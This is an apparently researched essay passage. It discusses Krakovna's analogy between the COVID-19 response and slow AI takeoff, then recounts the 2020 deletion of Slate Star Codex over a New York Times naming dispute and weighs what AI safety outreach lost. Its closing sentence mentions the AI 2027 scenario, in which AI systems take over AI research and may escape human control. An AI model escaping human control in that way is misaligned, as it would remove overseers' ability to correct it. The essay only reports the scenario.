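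"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to transforming the world. Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff seems safer because it gives people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and that most governments wasted them.

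They had experience of earlier epidemics such as SARS, but failed to adapt what they had learned to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. General AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make familiar precautions ineffective. Experts had also predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China. Most did neither, although these measures were cheap and the danger was widely recognised and easier to picture than the danger from advanced AI.

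People were also slow to agree that the virus was a serious threat. In March 2020 people were still calling it "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted to act in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because sceptics could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI until it was too late. Rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, or it might only produce chaos. Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent before general AI arrived.

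Shah made the best objection in the comments. Most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but a slow takeoff would allow years. Alignment researchers also hope to find out why weak systems fail and fix the causes before anyone builds powerful ones, whereas governments in 2020 could only limit the damage from a disease that already existed. Shah thought the fair comparison was with what governments should have done before anyone knew COVID-19 was coming.

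Krakovna replied that governments can make pandemics less likely, for instance by tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but doubted they could prevent pandemics altogether. Shah had also argued that the pandemic brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as AI improved. Another commenter answered that governments had failed even at problems they understood, and Shah conceded the point.

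Shah's point about time is a good answer to the worry that governments are slow, but a weaker one to the worry about agreement. As Shah acknowledged, AI may never cause a crisis that forces quick decisions, as the virus did in March. Extra years help only if people use them, and governments had done little with years of warnings about a coronavirus.

Krakovna was not very confident in the analogy and called the COVID-19 response only a minor update to an existing view of AI risk. In a later review of the post, Krakovna still endorsed its claims and added new failures, such as Britain locking down late against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. But governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave Krakovna some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new danger resembles a past one.

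## Why was Slate Star Codex deleted in June 2020, and what did that mean for AI safety?

Scott Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 22 June 2020 because a New York Times reporter was going to print his surname. Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote under his real first and middle names. The blog covered science, medicine, philosophy, politics and artificial intelligence, and was one of the main meeting places of the rationalist community. He had started out on LessWrong, and much of the community followed him when he opened his own blog in 2013.

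The blog reached far more people than anything written for AI safety researchers. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon that it had about 20,000 visits a day. Its 2020 reader survey was filled in by 8,043 people (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020), more than three times the number who subscribed to the Alignment Newsletter a year later. Most of the blog's readers had no professional connection to AI, but Alexander thought it was popular in the technology industry because it discussed scientific and technological progress, especially AI.

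### How many people came to the field through the blog?

The best figures come from surveys of effective altruists. In 2019, 6.8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through Slate Star Codex. Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein's *EA Survey 2020* reported that the share was 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points lower a year later, which puts it at about 5%, or roughly 95 of the 1,912 people who answered. Personal contacts had introduced 16% and 80,000 Hours had introduced 13%. People who came from the blog tended to be less involved in the movement, though this may be because they had joined more recently.

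In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people from a group closer to AI safety. Most of them worked on or were interested in protecting the long-term future, which includes reducing the risk from AI. Only 4% had first met these ideas in a school or university class, and even fewer had first met them on Slate Star Codex, so the blog had introduced fewer than ten of the respondents to them. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, named ten organisations, authors and other influences that had mattered most to the respondents. The blog wasn't one of them, although Rose published only part of the ranking.

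These figures probably understate the blog's importance, because people can hear of an idea in one place and become convinced of it in another. By 2024, about 25% of the effective altruists surveyed said the blog, by then renamed, had been important in getting them involved, though only 8.4% had first heard of the movement there. Excluding people who reached the survey through the blog lowers the 25% to 17%, which is still a large share for one writer.

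### The article and the deletion

Alexander told readers in early March to prepare for a possible catastrophe, according to the New Yorker article *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (Lewis-Kraus, 2020). He had also read through the medical research and decided that masks would probably help, while official American advice was still against them.

In June, Cade Metz, a New York Times technology reporter, began asking people around the blog for interviews. In the post that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had described a "mostly positive" article about the blog as a gathering place for people in tech and about how it had been ahead on some aspects of the coronavirus.

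In *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), Alexander wrote that he had learned of the article in "early 2020". But in the June 2020 deletion post, he said he had talked to Metz the week before, and the Washington Free Beacon also dated Metz's first interview requests to that week. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also remembered hearing about the article from Metz in June. Alexander's later account is almost certainly just imprecise about the date.

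The pandemic was only part of the reason for the article. Alexander later learned that a reader had recommended the blog to Metz as a subject, and in messages to other people Metz stressed its influence in Silicon Valley. The dispute over the article was unrelated to the virus.

The interview never got to the virus. Alexander began by asking whether the article would include his real name, which Metz had discovered. After consulting an editor, Metz said the paper couldn't publish the article without it. Alexander said that Metz had apologised and that he believed him. He warned the paper about a day ahead, at most, that he would delete the blog, and then took down all 1,557 posts. "If there's no blog, there's no story," he wrote in the one post he left up. He asked readers to complain politely to the paper's technology editor.

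### Should the paper have printed the name?

Alexander worried about his patients. Psychiatrists try to reveal little about themselves, and a patient who searched for his name would have found years of his opinions. He also thought his clinic might fire him, which would leave his patients without their doctor. He had received death threats, and one of his commenters had recently reported a swatting, in which a false emergency call brings armed police to someone's home. Alexander lived with ten housemates, two of them small children.

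The Times normally uses real names for transparency and accountability. Its spokesperson wouldn't discuss an unpublished article, but said that with newsworthy or influential people the paper aims to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". Alexander was a reasonable subject because prominent technology executives read his blog, and his identity was relevant to a story about him. His name was also hardly a secret, since he had blogged under it in the early 2010s and published papers under it, and some readers had already worked it out.

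Alexander answered this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Still Alive* (2021). He wanted to keep an ordinary patient or employer from finding the blog by searching his name, and had never hoped to stop a determined searcher. When he first applied for psychiatry posts, an interviewer had found his earlier blog and asked whether it made him unprofessional. He got no post that year, so he deleted that blog and started again under a pseudonym. This is a good answer, since an article in a national newspaper would have made the connection easy for anyone to find. But he also admitted that his case wasn't especially strong, because the death threats weren't very credible and anonymity mainly let him feel "safe and comfortable".

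The paper had also made exceptions for other people. It had profiled a left-wing podcast and called one of its hosts only by his pseudonym, Virgil Texas, even though the subject of a profile is harder to leave unnamed than a source. It had quoted a pseudonymous baseball expert and granted anonymity to an Apple executive "for privacy reasons". A regular contributor to Slate Star Codex who wrote as "bean" said that Metz had readily agreed to use that name in his article about the blog.

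The rules therefore probably left the editor a choice. The Desk (2020) quoted Corbett, of the Times, as saying that no set of guidelines could cover every situation and that the paper had to balance fairness and privacy against telling readers what it knew. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander offering to explain the paper's standards, and each explained them differently. Lewis-Kraus, a former writer for the paper's magazine, thought the paper had a flexible policy and had perhaps applied it clumsily. The paper could have left out Alexander's real surname without losing much from the article.

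### The reaction

According to Alexander, 513,000 people read the deletion post, while the whole blog usually had about 600,000 page views a month. More than 6,000 people signed a petition within a few days, including the philosopher Peter Singer, the psychologist Steven Pinker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Alexander later put the total at 7,500 and Aaronson at 8,000. Many readers cancelled their New York Times subscriptions.

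In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, Aaronson called the deletion terrible news, although he had known and trusted Metz from earlier reporting on quantum computing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a friend of Alexander's, sent the technology editor an open letter. In *New York Times, Please Do Not Threaten The Safety of Scott Alexander* (2020), he predicted "large-scale permanent hostility to reporters" among the internet's best writers. Readers added their own letters below the post on LessWrong. One had seen mainstream journalism as fairly unbiased and now threatened to boycott the *Times*.

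Other supporters were much less polite. Alexander hadn't named Metz, but the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan did on Twitter within hours, and urged people in the industry to stop talking to the Times. Hundreds or thousands of emails reached the editor's own work inbox. Alexander had assumed she had staff to sort them, and he later apologised.

Some supporters decided that the Times was punishing Alexander for his opinions or for criticising the news business. Lewis-Kraus found this an odd conclusion for people so interested in cognitive bias, since reporters pick up stories through casual contacts all the time. Some people on LessWrong also asked others to consider that people might reasonably disagree about when to print a real name. By January, Alexander had come to think that the Times had wanted to write "a fairly boring article" and that he'd had the bad luck to get an editor who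 followed the naming rule closely.

Lewis-Kraus also wondered whether Alexander's real reason for deleting the blog was fear of what a reporter might find in it. Alexander and his friends had spent the previous week worrying about a hostile article. But he told the Washington Free Beacon that he didn't believe Metz intended one, and his argument with Metz had been about the use of his real name from the start.

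### Astral Codex Ten and the February article

Alexander put the old posts back online in July 2020, with comments closed, but didn't blog regularly again until the following year. In the meantime he left his job, got advice about his security and prepared to open a low-cost psychiatric practice. On 21 January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack, and gave his surname in the opening post. On 13 February the Times published its article, which he believed it had dropped, under the title "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

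Metz presented the blog as the centre of the rationalist community and "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche", worth understanding because technology companies' decisions affect millions of people. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* quotes passages in which he wrote that the blog's open discussions attracted a wide range of people, including white supremacists and neo-fascists. He also wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ, and had compared some feminists to the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Other passages connected the blog to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley such as the investor Peter Thiel.

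Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray on a different point, that poor people need a guaranteed income more than programming lessons. The paragraph he reproduced supports this and doesn't mention race. But the link to Murray wasn't entirely arbitrary. Lewis-Kraus had reported that in 2017 Alexander placed himself on the "hereditarian left", which accepts that genes matter a great deal in human affairs but holds that society should act as if they didn't. Alexander had meant the Voldemort line to describe one group of feminists, whom he accused of bullying, and had since asked readers to stop quoting it. He had met Thiel once, at a party.

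He also called the article retaliation for his protest, citing warnings from people "in the know." Three weeks earlier, he had written that nobody at the paper had borne him ill will, at least originally. A simpler explanation for the change of tone is that Metz proposed a friendly profile and received a flood of angry messages, which would make any reporter want to know why the blog inspired such loyalty.

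Many readers disliked the article. Aaronson found no false statements in it but thought it insinuated bad motives through its word choice and omissions. Matthew Yglesias complained in Slow Boring that Metz argued by association instead of examining what rationalists believe. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith pointed out that technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump, so any right-wing influence from the blog was not yet visible. *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, also argued that rationalists had far less influence in Silicon Valley than Metz implied.

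The technology journalist Eric Newcomer publicly defended the article and, in *Weekend reading*, pointed to the crowd in the blog's comments. Metz had good support on that point, because Lewis-Kraus had already described a small, loud group of commenters who kept returning to race and genetics, and thought outsiders were right to criticise those discussions. Alexander had written a 30,000-word rebuttal of the far-right "neoreactionaries", but let them keep commenting because he preferred arguing with bad ideas to banning them.

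Metz mentioned AI safety only in passing. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, a "self-described AI researcher". He wrote that DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg feared that AI could turn against humanity and therefore felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson objected that this made a sensible concern sound sinister, and said that leading AI experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the field.

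According to Aaronson, the article also left out the rationalists' early warnings about the coronavirus, although Metz had told him in June that these warnings were part of his reason for writing it. That omission is harder to defend than the wording, because readers deciding whether to take this community's fears about AI seriously would have wanted to know that it had recently been right about another danger.

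### What AI safety lost

Researchers lost very little, because they published on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which carried on as before, and Alexander's old posts were back within weeks. General readers lost more, since they went about seven months without new posts. If about 95 people in the 2020 survey had found effective altruism through the blog in a little over seven years, the blog brought in about 13 a year, or eight in seven months. The survey missed many members of the movement, so the true number would be higher, but only some of these people would have gone on to work on AI. The archive was also online for most of the seven months, and the dispute brought the blog new readers.

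The later surveys don't show clear damage either. Sleegers and Moss listed the blog in *EA Survey 2022* among the sources that had become less common, but LessWrong and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had also declined, and neither had been offline. The blog's share then rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. Much of that rise may come from who answered, because the 2024 figure is 4.6% without the people who had followed a link from the blog.

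Zvi's prediction of lasting hostility to reporters is harder to check. Some of the people Aaronson suggested to Metz refused to talk, and a few were furious that he had passed on their email addresses. After the article came out, Aaronson said he would still talk to journalists, even Metz, but his readers talked him out of it, and Aaronson (2021) returned to the subject two days later. These cases involve rationalists and their friends, some of whom were wary of the press before the deletion. Nobody seems to have asked AI safety researchers as a group about this. There is no sign that the dispute influenced the AI Safety Camp team that held back its survey results.

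Alexander became more prominent in the debate about AI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and may escape human control within a few years.
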